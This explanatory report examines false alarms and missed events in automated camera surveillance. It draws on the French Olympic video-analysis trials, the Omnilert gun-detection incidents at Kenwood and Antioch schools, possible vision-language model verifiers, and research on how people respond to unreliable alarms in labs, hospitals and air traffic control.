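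At the Cannes film festival, a poorly adjusted system raised 37,194 alarms, none of which required anyone to intervene on the ground. Over the festival's 12 days, that was about 3,100 alarms a day, or one every 28 seconds. Cannes used no more than 17 cameras, so each raised over 180 alarms a day on average. Only one municipal police officer was on duty at the alert screen at any time, and nearly a third of the alarms went unprocessed.

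### Technical and operational false positives

The committee separates two kinds of alert that users often call false positives. In a technical false positive, the software makes a mistake, such as reporting a puddle as a suitcase. In an operational false positive, the software correctly reports an event it is set to detect, but the event is of no interest to staff, such as an authorised worker being on the track. Only the technical kind is strictly a false alarm. TfL uses the label "valid (no action required)" for much the same cases as the operational kind, and excludes them from its 1% figure.

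The French results depend heavily on what each operator counted as relevant. SNCF counted an abandoned object if it was dangerous by nature or if staff couldn't see what was inside, so it included suitcases but not brooms. RATP counted the cases that staff passed on to its security control room.

| Olympic alerts | Total | Technical false positives | Correct but not relevant | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
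| SNCF, abandoned objects | 270 | 168 (62%) | 81 (30%) | 21 (8%) |
| RATP, abandoned objects | 193 | 151 (78%) | 40 (21%) | 2 (1%) |
| RATP, forbidden zones | 1,546 | 324 (21%) | 1,211 (78%) | 11 (0.7%) |
| RATP, crowd density | 346 | 41 (12%) | 304 (88%) | 1 (0.3%) |

The 81 correct but irrelevant objects at SNCF were all cleaning or maintenance equipment. Most of the 168 technical errors involved station furniture, and another 35 reflections, puddles or light.

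Better image recognition would barely have increased the share of RATP's forbidden-zone alerts that were relevant. With no technical errors, the software would still have produced 1,222 correct alerts for 11 relevant cases, raising the share from 0.7% to 0.9%. To increase it further, the operator has to change what the system reports, or when. RATP also attributes the low share to the large number of security teams in its stations, who were already dealing with many of the situations the cameras detected.

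Some detections are hard to classify as correct or as false alarms. If a suitcase stands alone for a minute while its owner waits just outside the picture, it isn't abandoned, but nobody could know that from the image. The committee accepts counting this detection as correct, because a person should check. Counting it as an error gives a lower precision for the same software, so figures from two operators are comparable only if both use the same rule.

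### Why the trials say so little about missed events

Users in the French experiment rarely checked the video for events that the software had missed, citing a lack of time and staff. The committee had asked several times for checks on samples of footage, but some users carried out only a few and the others none. The committee also wanted staff to stage intrusions, abandoned bags and small fires. SNCF had planned to measure recall but could not do so under the conditions and deadlines of the experiment, according to the French Senate report *Bilan de la mise en œuvre de la loi* (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025).

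SNCF compared its incident records with the alerts, but found no recorded incident of the right type at a time and place that the software covered. On 30 July 2024, for example, there were crowding problems at the Gare de Lyon in Paris, but none of the cameras set up to measure crowd density could see them. The station's staff therefore got no alert, just as they would have if the software had failed to recognise the crowd.

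The most direct check took place at Vaires-sur-Marne, the Olympic rowing venue, where the software reported two police patrols entering a monitored zone. At the committee's request, the police checked and confirmed that no other patrol had been there that day. Detecting two patrols out of two is encouraging, but it shows only that recall is above about 22%, with 95% confidence.

Some users had also chosen settings that made alerts very unlikely. RATP set the speed threshold for sudden crowd movements so high that it got no alerts during the Olympics. Users often set the density threshold at more than ten people with over five per square metre, and there were no such alerts during the film festival. Strict settings were a reasonable way to protect staff from interruptions, but the users did not measure how many real events they missed, so the low rates of false alerts for crowds are weak evidence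 of good detection.

### Weather, darkness and camera position

The software performed differently in real places than in the laboratory tests the French state had used to choose it. Users had calibrated many cameras in fine weather, and heavy rain at the start of the Olympics made detection so unreliable that they had to switch some cameras off temporarily. At the Gare du Nord, puddles and extra furniture added for the Games caused false alerts for abandoned objects. At Willesden Green, direct sunlight and the shadows it cast over benches also affected detection.

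The software was much less effective at night, even with infrared. This is a serious weakness for a railway, because the French operators see most intrusions onto the tracks at night. The software worked better in enclosed spaces, such as metro corridors, than in open ones.

A camera high on a pole is safer from theft and damage, but people look smaller and the angle is worse. Cameras closer to the ground generally produced fewer false alerts, though one too close to a crowd doesn't capture whole bodies and counts people badly. If someone knocks or moves a camera, the forbidden zone drawn on its picture no longer matches the real one, which causes false alarms and missed events until staff recalibrate it.

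Perspective caused many of the errors at platform edges. Operators draw the forbidden zone as a polygon on a flat image. A passenger standing safely on the platform can have their head and shoulders inside the polygon because they appear in front of the track. The operator can shrink the zone, but it may then miss someone sitting on the platform edge. SNCF also had trouble excluding passengers who were getting on or off trains.

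SNCF initially spent almost two weeks calibrating the software before each event. During 23 days of calibration before the Games, 66% of its alerts were false, compared with about 43% of its intrusion and object alerts in live use. The mix of alerts may also have changed, so calibration might not explain the whole improvement. Users could calibrate only with an interior ministry official present, which limited how much they did. They also wanted to pause cameras that kept raising false alerts, but the software had no option for this.

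The live system showed the camera's picture without marking what had triggered the alert, so staff had to work it out themselves. RATP would have liked a marker, but SNCF preferred none, so that staff would analyse the picture without being influenced by the software.

### Few interventions, but satisfied users

The committee found very few interventions that depended on the software. The Paris police made one and SNCF made seven, six of them for intrusions. But a single serious case could justify many false alerts. One alert led SNCF staff to a person who had crawled under a locomotive on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord. SNCF argues that, besides the danger to the person's life, an accident there could have blocked trains between Paris and London for hours.

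RATP's record is harder to interpret because its account differs from the committee's. RATP reports 62 operational interventions based directly on alerts. The committee describes the same number as cases that staff passed to the control room for further checks, only some of which led to an intervention.

The Olympics were also an unusual test because around 30,000 police and gendarmes were on duty in the Paris region on an average day, so officers often saw problems before any camera picked them up. SNCF did not use the software at the stations beside the Stade de France, which were already full of officers, or in places where its nearest staff were too far away to respond in time. The committee concluded that such systems are most useful where there are too few people to watch the whole area but enough to react quickly.

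Most users still liked the system. Almost all the RATP and SNCF staff the committee met wanted it to become permanent, and in an internal SNCF survey, five of six video operators wanted the trials to continue. One SNCF operator said the false alerts didn't bother him because he always understood what had caused them. Police and Cannes staff were less enthusiastic (one police officer told the committee, "it may be the future, not the present"), and the large number of early alerts had discouraged some of them.

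The number of alerts probably explains part of this difference. SNCF's staff received an average of 28 a day, which the company could handle without extra people. This was less than 1% of the load in Cannes during the film festival. The Cannes staff became much more positive at later events, after the city raised the alert thresholds and improved the equipment. Experiments on how people respond to unreliable alarms give more direct evidence about this than satisfaction surveys.

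### From the Senate report to the 2030 Winter Games

Dumont and de La Gontrie concluded that the results were too limited to justify making the system permanent or abandoning it. Users had tested only two products, mostly for a day or two at a time. The senators recommended extending the experiment, giving users more freedom to choose and adjust the software, and strengthening safeguards and evaluation. Their conclusion is reasonable given the technical evidence, but an extension will reveal little about missed events unless users stage such events or check samples of video.

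France then dealt with the question in its law on the 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps. The Sénat adopted the final text in February 2026. The bill extended the experiment to 31 December 2027. *Amendement N° CL45* (Guitton, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) would have ended it a year earlier, but was not adopted. During the debate in the Assemblée nationale, one speaker pointed out that the extension would end before the Games, but thought it long enough because an experiment shouldn't go on for ever.

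Supporters later tried to close that gap with an amendment to another bill in the Assemblée nationale, which would have moved the end date to 31 December 2030. In July 2026, Parliament passed a public order law called RIPOST, after dropping a handful of measures, according to RTL's *Rodéos, protoxyde d'azote, amende pour consommation de stupéfiants* (2026). *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), by La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that opposes the law, lists algorithmic video surveillance among the law's main measures. Laurent Nuñez, the minister behind the law, had been the Paris prefect of police during the Olympics and a member of the evaluation committee, and had publicly supported extending the experiment. Under the 2027 end date, the experiment would end more than two years before the Winter Games, so using it there would require later legislation.

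### Predictions for vision-language models

The French evaluation mentions vision-language models only in a footnote, with the prediction that these newer tools will perform very well but be complex to regulate. The experiment did not test the prediction about performance. Vision-language models could plausibly avoid some of the errors, since a general model has probably seen enough fountains and car headlights to tell them from a fire. But in tests on recorded video, they raised many false alarms on safe videos, so good performance should not be assumed for every event.

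Written instructions could also reduce operational false positives. An operator could instruct a vision-language model to ignore cleaning equipment and people in railway work clothes, which might have removed all 81 irrelevant objects at SNCF. But a model can't detect a suitcase's owner outside the picture, and an orange vest doesn't show whether someone has permission to be on the track. An instruction to ignore such vests would also suppress the alarm for a real worker in the path of a train.

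Vision-language models may be worse than these older systems at judging whether someone has crossed a line. The older software compares a person's position in the image with a polygon, which is crude but consistent. The small models in Zhou's experiment classified workers as hazardous even when they were far from the excavator. A railway could avoid this problem by using a detector and a polygon to generate alerts, and a vision-language model only to verify them.

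Such a verifier would have been cheap for SNCF, which had 28 alerts a day across all its cameras. Checking the alarms at the Cannes festival would have cost about 1,300 dollars a day at the earlier price estimate for Claude Opus 4.7. A new trial could save the images from every alert, have staff label them, and then run several models on them. This would measure how many of the detector's false alarms a verifier rejects and how many correct alerts it wrongly rejects, without exposing staff to an untested system. Researchers probably can't do this with the Willesden Green alerts, because TfL deleted most of its images after 14 days.

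The French precision figures are a poor guide to rarer events, whichever model a railway uses. Three quarters of SNCF's intrusion alerts were correct, mainly because intrusions were common. It recorded 660 correct intrusion alerts in 56 days, or about 12 a day. The 233 false alerts came from at most about 300 cameras, which is at least 1.4 a day per 100 cameras. That is an impressive result for real stations, and close to the one false alarm a day that most control rooms could tolerate. But at that rate, only about 1 alert in 560 would be real for the rail operator in the earlier example, which has one fall a year.

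The effects of rain, darkness, distance and failed connections should carry over more directly, because a vision-language model would receive the same pictures from the cameras. The size of these effects could differ between models. An operator can measure them by replaying its worst footage, such as a wet night on an outdoor platform, before it connects a new model to live alerts.

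## Gun detection in schools

The European trials gave weapon detectors very little to find. School districts in the United States have used gun detectors on a much larger scale, and one product, Omnilert's Gun Detect, is publicly known to have both raised a false alarm and missed a real gun. In October 2025, it wrongly flagged something in a teenager's hand as a gun at a school near Baltimore, and police handcuffed him and his friends. In January 2025, it raised no alert when a student opened fire in a Nashville school cafeteria. Gun Detect is built only to detect guns, and people verify its detections.

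### From camera to police

Omnilert, a Virginia company, sold emergency notification systems long before it added gun detection. Its software searches images from a school's existing cameras for objects that look like firearms. Matthews reports in *What is Omnilalert?* (2026) that the company says its users include more than 600 schools in 50 districts. When Baltimore County ordered the software for 7,000 cameras, Omnilert (2023) called it the largest deployment of visual gun detection in the country. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), every school in the district has had the system since spring 2024.

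The software estimates how likely an object is to be a weapon. If the estimate is above a threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the images and decide whether to forward them. The district's safety staff then validate or cancel the alert, and call the police only if they validate it. However, principals, other school staff and some police personnel also receive the alert before anyone in the district has validated it. The district says these copies are for awareness only.

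The contract costs $2.6 million over three years, according to The Baltimore Banner. The software runs on 9,500 cameras according to the state's inspector general for education, or just over 7,000 according to the district, so it costs 25 to 34 cents per camera per day. Even the cheapest vision-language model in the June cost estimate would cost $49 a day, more than a hundred times as much. A school district could hardly afford to have such a model watch every camera, but it could afford to have one check alerts.

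### What the inspector general's figures mean

The inspector general investigated the system after complaints that it was ineffective and targeted students of colour. According to Matthews, the findings cover alerts from November 2023 to November 2025. Omnilert's reviewers removed 96% of the software's initial detections, and fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded to the district required a call to the police. At those rates, out of 100,000 initial detections, 4,000 would reach the district and fewer than 40 would require a call. The Banner also reports the 1% figure, but the 96% figure comes from Matthews' article, which Newsweek's staff produced with the help of an AI assistant.

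The Banner reported that staff received thousands of alerts. If there were 5,000 over the two years, the district received about seven a day across all its schools, or 15 per school per year. That is one alert every 10 to 14 days per 100 cameras, far below the one false alarm a day that most control rooms could tolerate. The software alone would have produced about two detections a day per 100 cameras, so the company's reviewers greatly reduce the staff's workload.

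The share of alerts that needed police was still tiny because guns in schools are so rare. The students' lawsuit over the Baltimore County incident, filed in November 2026, cites the inspector general and describes more than 99% of the alerts as false positives. Matthews points out that the inspector general's finding was narrower. Some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A camera can't distinguish a good replica from a real pistol, and most schools would want to hear about either. At least some of these alerts were operational false positives rather than technical ones, in the French evaluation's terms. An alert about an armed police officer would also be correct but wouldn't require a call to the police.

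The figure can also mislead in the other direction, because an alert that leads to a police call may still be false. The share of alerts that involved a real gun could therefore be well below 1%. The figure also doesn't measure how many guns the software missed, or how many Omnilert's reviewers wrongly dismissed among the 96%.

Evidence of successes is mostly second-hand. Julian Jones, a county councilman who had called for a review of the system, said in a joint statement with the district and police that they had shown him cases in which it "helped prevent bad outcomes". He didn't say how many, or whether they involved real guns. Gizmodo reported that Sean Braisted, a spokesman for the Nashville district, said the system had detected guns in the past. Both statements are plausible, but they rely on the word of organisations that chose the product and were defending it after a failure.

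### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen and three friends were sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, waiting for a ride home from football practice and eating Doritos. The district has published this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it |
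| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, who calls the local police precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

According to the students' complaint, as described in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. Two days after the incident, Allen told Griffin (2025) that the police had found only the empty bag on him.

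Accounts differ on what set off the software. A company spokesperson said that the lighting on the bag, among other problems with the image, made it look like a gun. The inspector general placed more emphasis on Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item at a slight angle near his hip or pocket. Both explanations could be right, because a detector can respond to a shiny object and to the way someone holds it. If the hand's position mattered most, then phones, keys and bottles could cause the same error, and retraining the software on pictures of chip bags would do little to prevent it.

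The software put the probability of a gun at 90%, according to *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), a press release from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the alerts that reached the district needed police, so if that score was typical of them, the scores were far too high as probabilities. Replica guns could explain only part of the gap. The Kenwood score may have been unusually high, but anyone who reads "90%" on a phone will probably take it literally. An alert would be more useful if it showed how often past alerts with similar scores had involved a real gun.

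Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias in the software, reasoning that it analyzes moving objects and doesn't take race or gender into account. That rules out deliberate targeting, but a system that doesn't use race can still make more errors about some groups, for instance if it is worse at distinguishing objects from darker skin. Checking for this would require comparing false alarms across groups of students. The grandfather also questioned whether the principal would have reported white students, which testing the software couldn't answer because it concerns a human decision.

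### How a cancelled alert still brought police

At Kenwood, school safety staff and the police representative recognised within about two minutes that the alert was a mistake, but it remained on other people's phones. Fifteen people had received it, five from the school system and ten from the police department.

The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to zoom in. The inspector general found that a phone user zooming in on the student's hand could overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking to police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

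The system presented the evidence for a gun more prominently than the decision that there was no gun. The alert would have been much harder to misread if cancelling it had put the word "cancelled" across the image, although a screenshot taken before then could still have preserved the old version. According to *Omnilert*, a summary of the complaint by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active.

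District rules required the principal to deal directly with the central safety office. The resource officer and the precinct could each have checked the alert's status, but neither did so in time, even though a police department representative had already helped to cancel it. Officers arrived at the school responding to a report of a person with a weapon, with none of the doubt that an unverified automated alert should raise. After the search, one officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert," according to the complaint.

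Sending copies of each alert to many people can undo much of the benefit of a verifier. Suppose the district cancels nearly all of 5,000 alerts over two years, and each goes to twelve people who have no part in the decision. That creates about 60,000 chances for someone to call the police about a cancelled alert. If the probability is 1 in 10,000 each time, the district should expect about six mistaken calls. With two such recipients instead of twelve, it should expect about one.

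Charles County, another Maryland district that installed Omnilert in 2023, sends alerts only to its security team. Its director of school safety, Jason Stoddard, said that the district had not had any false positives, according to FOP Lodge 4, a police union lodge. If he meant that the software had never made a mistake, this is hard to believe given Baltimore County's record. He may have meant that no false alert had led to a response outside the security team, which would fit how the district handles alerts. But a principal who never receives an alert can't lock the doors, so the security team has to answer every alert promptly. A district could get most of the benefit of both approaches by alerting principals as soon as its safety staff validate an alert, which at Kenwood would have delayed the principal's alert by about two minutes.

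The inspector general recommended that Baltimore County review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. Omnilert had reportedly trained administrators before the launch, but investigators couldn't confirm this because the district provided no attendance records. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators and police partners in November 2025. Training is worthwhile, but it relies on principals remembering the procedure when a picture seems to show a student with a gun. The students' lawyers propose a stronger safeguard, in which the police dispatch system would log each cancellation automatically and dispatchers would check an alert's status before sending officers.

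Another false alarm brought police to Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County, soon after the Kenwood incident. Students had to move while officers investigated, according to Hoodline (2025). Handling cancellations better helps only when a reviewer recognises that an alarm is false.

On 17 November 2026, the four Kenwood students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board, and school and police officials. They allege unlawful searches, negligence and false imprisonment, and claim that Omnilert's reviewers should have caught the error. They want damages and an order barring the district from using Gun Detect or similar systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying and cancelling alerts. Omnilert has maintained that the system worked as designed because it detected a possible threat and passed it to people for review.

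That defence is reasonable for the software. Under the cost rule, an unsure reviewer should forward an image if the only consequence is that a trained person spends a minute looking at it. In Baltimore County, forwarding an image also sent it to people who could call armed police, which made each mistake far more dangerous.

### The missed gun at Antioch High School

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. He killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and wounded others before killing himself. The school district had signed a two-year, $1 million contract in 2023 for Omnilert's gun detection system. The day after the shooting, district spokesperson Sean Braisted said the system had failed to detect the pistol, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025).

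The district and the company gave different explanations for why the system didn't detect the gun. Musa reported for CNN that district officials thought the shooter was too far from the cameras. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said the weapon wasn't visible and denied that the system had failed to recognise it. In a later statement to WPLN News, Omnilert said the school ran the software on only about a quarter of its cameras, including one in the cafeteria that pointed at a different part of the room. The company understood that the shooter had kept the gun hidden until the shooting.

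How to prevent another miss depends on which explanation is right. If the gun was in the picture but too small to recognise, the school needed a closer or sharper camera, or better software. Better recognition would not have helped if the gun was outside the picture. The recording from that camera should show which it was.

Omnilert also points out that the same cafeteria camera later triggered an alert when police officers drew their guns. The alert is good evidence that the system was running, and it rules out a silent equipment failure like those at Willesden Green. But it is weak evidence of recall, because officers searching a building hold their guns in plain view.

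A school's chance of getting an alert depends on more than the detector's recall. It can be written as

$$r_{\text{school}} = P(\text{in view}) \times P(\text{visible} \mid \text{in view}) \times r_{\text{detector}}$$

The first term is the chance that the person with the gun passes a camera connected to the software, and the second is the chance that the gun is then visible and large enough in the picture. Suppose the detector recognises 90% of visible guns, but only a quarter of attackers pass a connected camera with the gun showing. The school would then get an alert in about 23% of attacks. A school that connects only a quarter of its cameras may do better than this, since it can choose the busiest locations and someone carrying a rifle down a corridor may pass several cameras. If the attacker has a handgun in a pocket or bag, even connecting every camera may not help until they draw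 it.

Omnilert promotes its software as a way to spot guns before anyone fires, and an alert can do much less once shooting has begun. At Kenwood, the district's review took up to two minutes, and police arrived six minutes after the principal's report. By the company's account, nobody could have seen the gun at Antioch until the attack began. If so, even a perfect detector could not have prevented the first shots, though an alert might still have helped by telling police where the shooter was or by triggering a lockdown. Skipping human review would save a minute or two, but then any false detection could send police to the school or lock it down.

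Antonyous Henin, a student whom the gunman shot in the arm, sued Omnilert and System Integrations in May 2026. System Integrations installed and maintained the system, according to Landymore's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*. According to Matthews, the suit alleges that the software was operating but failed to identify the handgun, and that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility limit detection. No court has established these allegations. Henin's lawyer also argues that Omnilert changed its marketing after the shooting.

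Nashville has since connected more cameras to Omnilert and added a second system, made by Evolv, in all its middle and high schools. More cameras raise the first term in the formula, but they also raise the number of false alarms roughly in proportion. If the school had the software on a quarter of its cameras and extended it to all of them, it should expect about four times as many false alarms.

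### Why a different threshold might not have helped

Changing the alert threshold would not clearly have prevented these two failures. If the Kenwood alert really scored 90%, a threshold strict enough to suppress it might also have suppressed many alerts about real guns. If Omnilert's account of Antioch is right, the gun was outside the picture, so no threshold could have revealed it.

The same applies to replacing the detector with a vision-language model. A model that checked alerts before anyone in the district received them might have recognised the chip bag and prevented the episode. But it would also have to recognise real guns reliably, and Qwen2.5-VL missed most of the shootings in the police-footage test. A verifier that rejected a large share of Omnilert's correct alerts along with its false alarms would not be worth using in a school.

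A district can measure the risk from detector errors without waiting for an attack. A staged weapons test like TfL's would work equally well in an empty school. The test should include a pistol held low against dark clothing and another at the far end of the cafeteria, and the district should publish the misses as well as the detections. In a separate drill, it could issue a test alert, cancel it two minutes later and check whether the principal, the resource officer and the police dispatcher all know about the cancellation.

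## How people respond to unreliable alarms

The expected-loss formula for the rail operator includes the share of real alerts that staff act on. Tests of camera systems rarely measure this share, but psychologists have studied it for decades in experiments with simple automated aids. The field evidence comes from hospital monitors and air traffic control. None of this research involved vision-language models, but people may well respond similarly to alarms from any kind of software.

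The term "alert fatigue" covers several problems. A supervisor who has seen fifty false track alarms may not believe the next one. At 2,880 alarms a day, a supervisor can't check every alarm, even if they believe them all. Each alert also interrupts other work, such as watching a crowded platform. Finally, staff may turn off even accurate alarms, as happened with the litter alerts at Willesden Green. Higher precision helps staff believe alarms, but it doesn't stop them from turning off accurate ones.

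### Compliance and reliance

Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance means relaxing when it is silent. According to the psychologist Joachim Meyer, false alarms reduce compliance and missed events reduce reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students in four groups. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting cursor on target while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range, which it did in 40 of the 80 trials.

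One group had no aid, and another had an aid that was always right. The other two had aids that were right 60% of the time, and the students knew which kind of error to expect. In the table, sensitivity (d′) measures how well people told failures from normal readings. Zero means they could not tell the two apart.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
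| Real alerts | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to report a failure | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Seconds to report after a real alert | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

People using the aid with false alarms took more than twice as long to report a failure as people with no aid, and they judged the gauge less accurately. The aid with misses did not reduce compliance, since people responded to its few alerts as fast as they did with the perfect aid.

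False alarms also reduced reliance, contrary to the simple account. Even before an alert, people whose aid gave false alarms steered worse than those with a perfect aid, apparently because they kept glancing at the gauge. One possible reason is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so people come to distrust the aid in general. Another is that the alerts themselves may have interrupted people, since the aid with false alarms sounded 72 times and the aid with misses only eight. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

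Pilots in a similar study did better with an alert that gave more false alarms but missed fewer conflicts. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots steer while watching for aircraft on a collision course. The alert made 10 false alarms and 10 misses per session block in one experiment, and 16 false alarms and 4 misses in the next. Pilots complied less with the second alert, but they steered better and spotted conflicts more accurately. The alert's precision fell only from 78% to 72%, compared with 56% for the aid with false alarms in the student experiment. A modest increase in false alarms may therefore be worthwhile if it prevents many misses.

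Staff monitoring a platform camera would see false alarms every day but might wait years to learn of a miss. They could quickly become less likely to act on alerts while still trusting that no alert means no fall, even if the system detected only half of all falls. A strict threshold helps staff keep trusting the alerts by reducing false alarms, but they may still take silence as proof that the track is clear.

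### The cry-wolf experiments

In *Cry Wolf* (1984), Shlomo Breznitz studied how false alarms make people lose belief in warnings. He warned volunteers that they would receive an electric shock, cancelled the shock, and warned them again. They showed less fear after the second warning. Fear is only indirect evidence of how people will act, but later experiments measured decisions.

LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, had students play the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting cost 1,000 dollars in play money, and failing to salt before a freeze cost 5,000. At these costs, salting pays whenever the chance of a freeze is at least 20%. A computer aid advised some groups to salt at that threshold and others at a lower or higher one. Half of the advised groups also saw the probability of a freeze. The analysis covered 354 people, and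 the costs in the table are expected values, which remove the effect of luck.

| Aid advises salting at | False share of its warnings | Freezes it warned of | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 18 of 18 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | 16 of 18 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 12 of 18 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 7 of 18 | $1,042 | $997 |

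The 20% advice, which had the most false alarms, did not help people who received it alone. They lost $1,084 a night, the same as a control group with no advice. They would have lost only $920 if they had always followed it, so their distrust cost them $164 a night. In an earlier version of the task, where 25 of 42 warnings were false, people followed the advice for an average of three nights before abandoning it.

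Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to costs, trust or compliance. Showing people the probability at the 20% threshold cut costs by $59 a night and raised compliance. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), the published version of the experiment, concludes that very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions. The evidence that very low rates did so is thin. The group with the fewest false alarms, at the 40% threshold, lost only $9 more a night than the group with the next fewest, and did slightly better than the group at the 20% threshold. Compliance did drop at 40%, but the advice missed most freezes, and people were right to overrule it.

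All these warnings were false between 53% and 68% of the time, a narrow range and far lower than most cameras could achieve for a rare event. Students using play money may also stop heeding a warning sooner than people whose lives depend on it. LeClerc cites field research in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily before a hurricane said they would evacuate again.

### Following, checking or ignoring

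Many people respond to alarms about as often as they expect them to be real. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found this pattern, called probability matching, in about 90% of participants. The rest responded to all the alarms or to none. Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell real alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are real, a person who responds to a random 75% of them makes the right choice 62.5% of the time, while one who always responds is right 75% of the time.

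Suppose a rail operator's staff responded to a random share of alerts equal to the share that were real. If 1 alert in 400 were real, a system that detected 90% of falls would lead staff to act on only about 0.2% of falls. A stricter system that detected 50% of falls, and half of whose alerts were real, would lead them to act on 25%.

Staff who can look at the picture should do much better than this. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues in a simulated chemical plant, with alarm precision ranging from 10% to 90%. When people could not check alarms, most either followed nearly all of them or ignored nearly all of them, and they ignored nearly all only when precision was 50% or lower. This all-or-nothing behaviour was less common when people could check, except with the least precise alarms.

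Schuler also pooled 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once. When precision was ten percentage points higher, blind compliance was about seven points higher and checking about five points lower. People switched from mostly checking alarms to mostly following them at a precision of around 70%, although the figures on checking come from only three studies.

A similar number appears in an earlier review by Wickens and Dixon (2007), who found that automated aids stopped helping when their reliability fell below about 70%. But their figure measures something different, the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct, including those where it raises no alarm. The rail operator's better model, with one false alarm a day, classifies more than 99.9999% of windows correctly, yet only 1 in 400 of its alerts is real. The 70% rule suits laboratory tasks in which events are common, and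 can't be used to judge whether a camera alarm for a rare event will help.

A more useful test compares the cost of checking with the cost of errors. Schuler presents a rule for this by Jessie Yang, his doctoral adviser. Let $p$ be the probability that an alert is real and $c_h$ the cost of checking it. If correct decisions are free and a check always reveals the truth, checking is the best choice when

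$$\frac{c_h}{C_{\text{miss}}} < p < 1 - \frac{c_h}{C_{\text{false}}}$$

If a check costs 50 cents, a missed fall 10 million dollars and a needless train stop 5,000 dollars, as assumed earlier, staff should check every alert with a chance between 1 in 20 million and 99.99% of being real. Below that range it is cheaper to ignore the alert, and above it to stop the train without checking.

The rule assumes that the only downside of checking an alarm is the staff time it takes. If a check takes ten seconds and the train is eight seconds away, staff should act before checking, even at a much lower probability of real danger than the rule would require. Someone also has to decide how bad a missed event is compared with a false alarm. Ugarov et al. (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, note that designers have little guidance on this beyond an assumption that people weigh both errors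 equally. That assumption would be absurd when a person is on the track, because missing them is far worse than a false alarm.

### Hospital alarms

Hospitals have the best-documented problem with excessive alarms. *Medical device alarm safety* (2013) was an official warning to US hospitals from the Joint Commission, which accredits them. According to ECRI (2013), a patient-safety organisation, the commission received 98 reports of alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of which involved a death. Hospitals underreport such events, so the true number was probably higher. The count covers every kind of alarm problem, so it doesn't show how many patients died because staff had stopped responding to alarms.

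The Joint Commission estimated that 85% to 99% of alarms needed no clinical intervention. ECRI's *Joint Commission Releases Sentinel Event Alert on Alarm Hazards* (2013) lists causes such as overly tight limits and default settings that nobody had adjusted for the patient. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day in intensive care. A nurse with two patients would hear one every two to five minutes.

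Most of these alarms are not errors by the monitor. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research that counted at least 950 alarms per patient per day, of which 71% were valid and 15% false. A real dip in oxygen that corrects itself in seconds may trigger a valid alarm. Such alarms are operational false positives in the French evaluation's terms, and delaying them by a few seconds might remove many.

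Nurses often silence alarms without finding out the cause. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* classed 39% of responses in intensive care as effective before nurses received a manual on alarm management, and 47% afterwards. The ineffective responses included responding late, ignoring the alarm, and silencing or deactivating it without investigating. Some of these responses may have been reasonable, since few alarms need action, so the figures are better evidence of how nurses respond to alarms than of harm to patients.

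Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a US children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly when their patient had set off more alarms needing no action in the previous two hours. This is consistent with nurses disbelieving the alarms, but a patient who sets off many alarms may also need more care, which would leave the nurse less time to respond. Because the study was observational, it can't fully separate the two explanations.

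### Air traffic control

Air traffic controllers seem to tolerate false alarms well. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records around 497 alerts at five US control centres. The alerts warn that two aircraft may come too close, and 47% of them were false. Controllers at the centres with the most false alerts did not respond to real ones more slowly or less often, which suggests that the false alerts had not made them distrust the system. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

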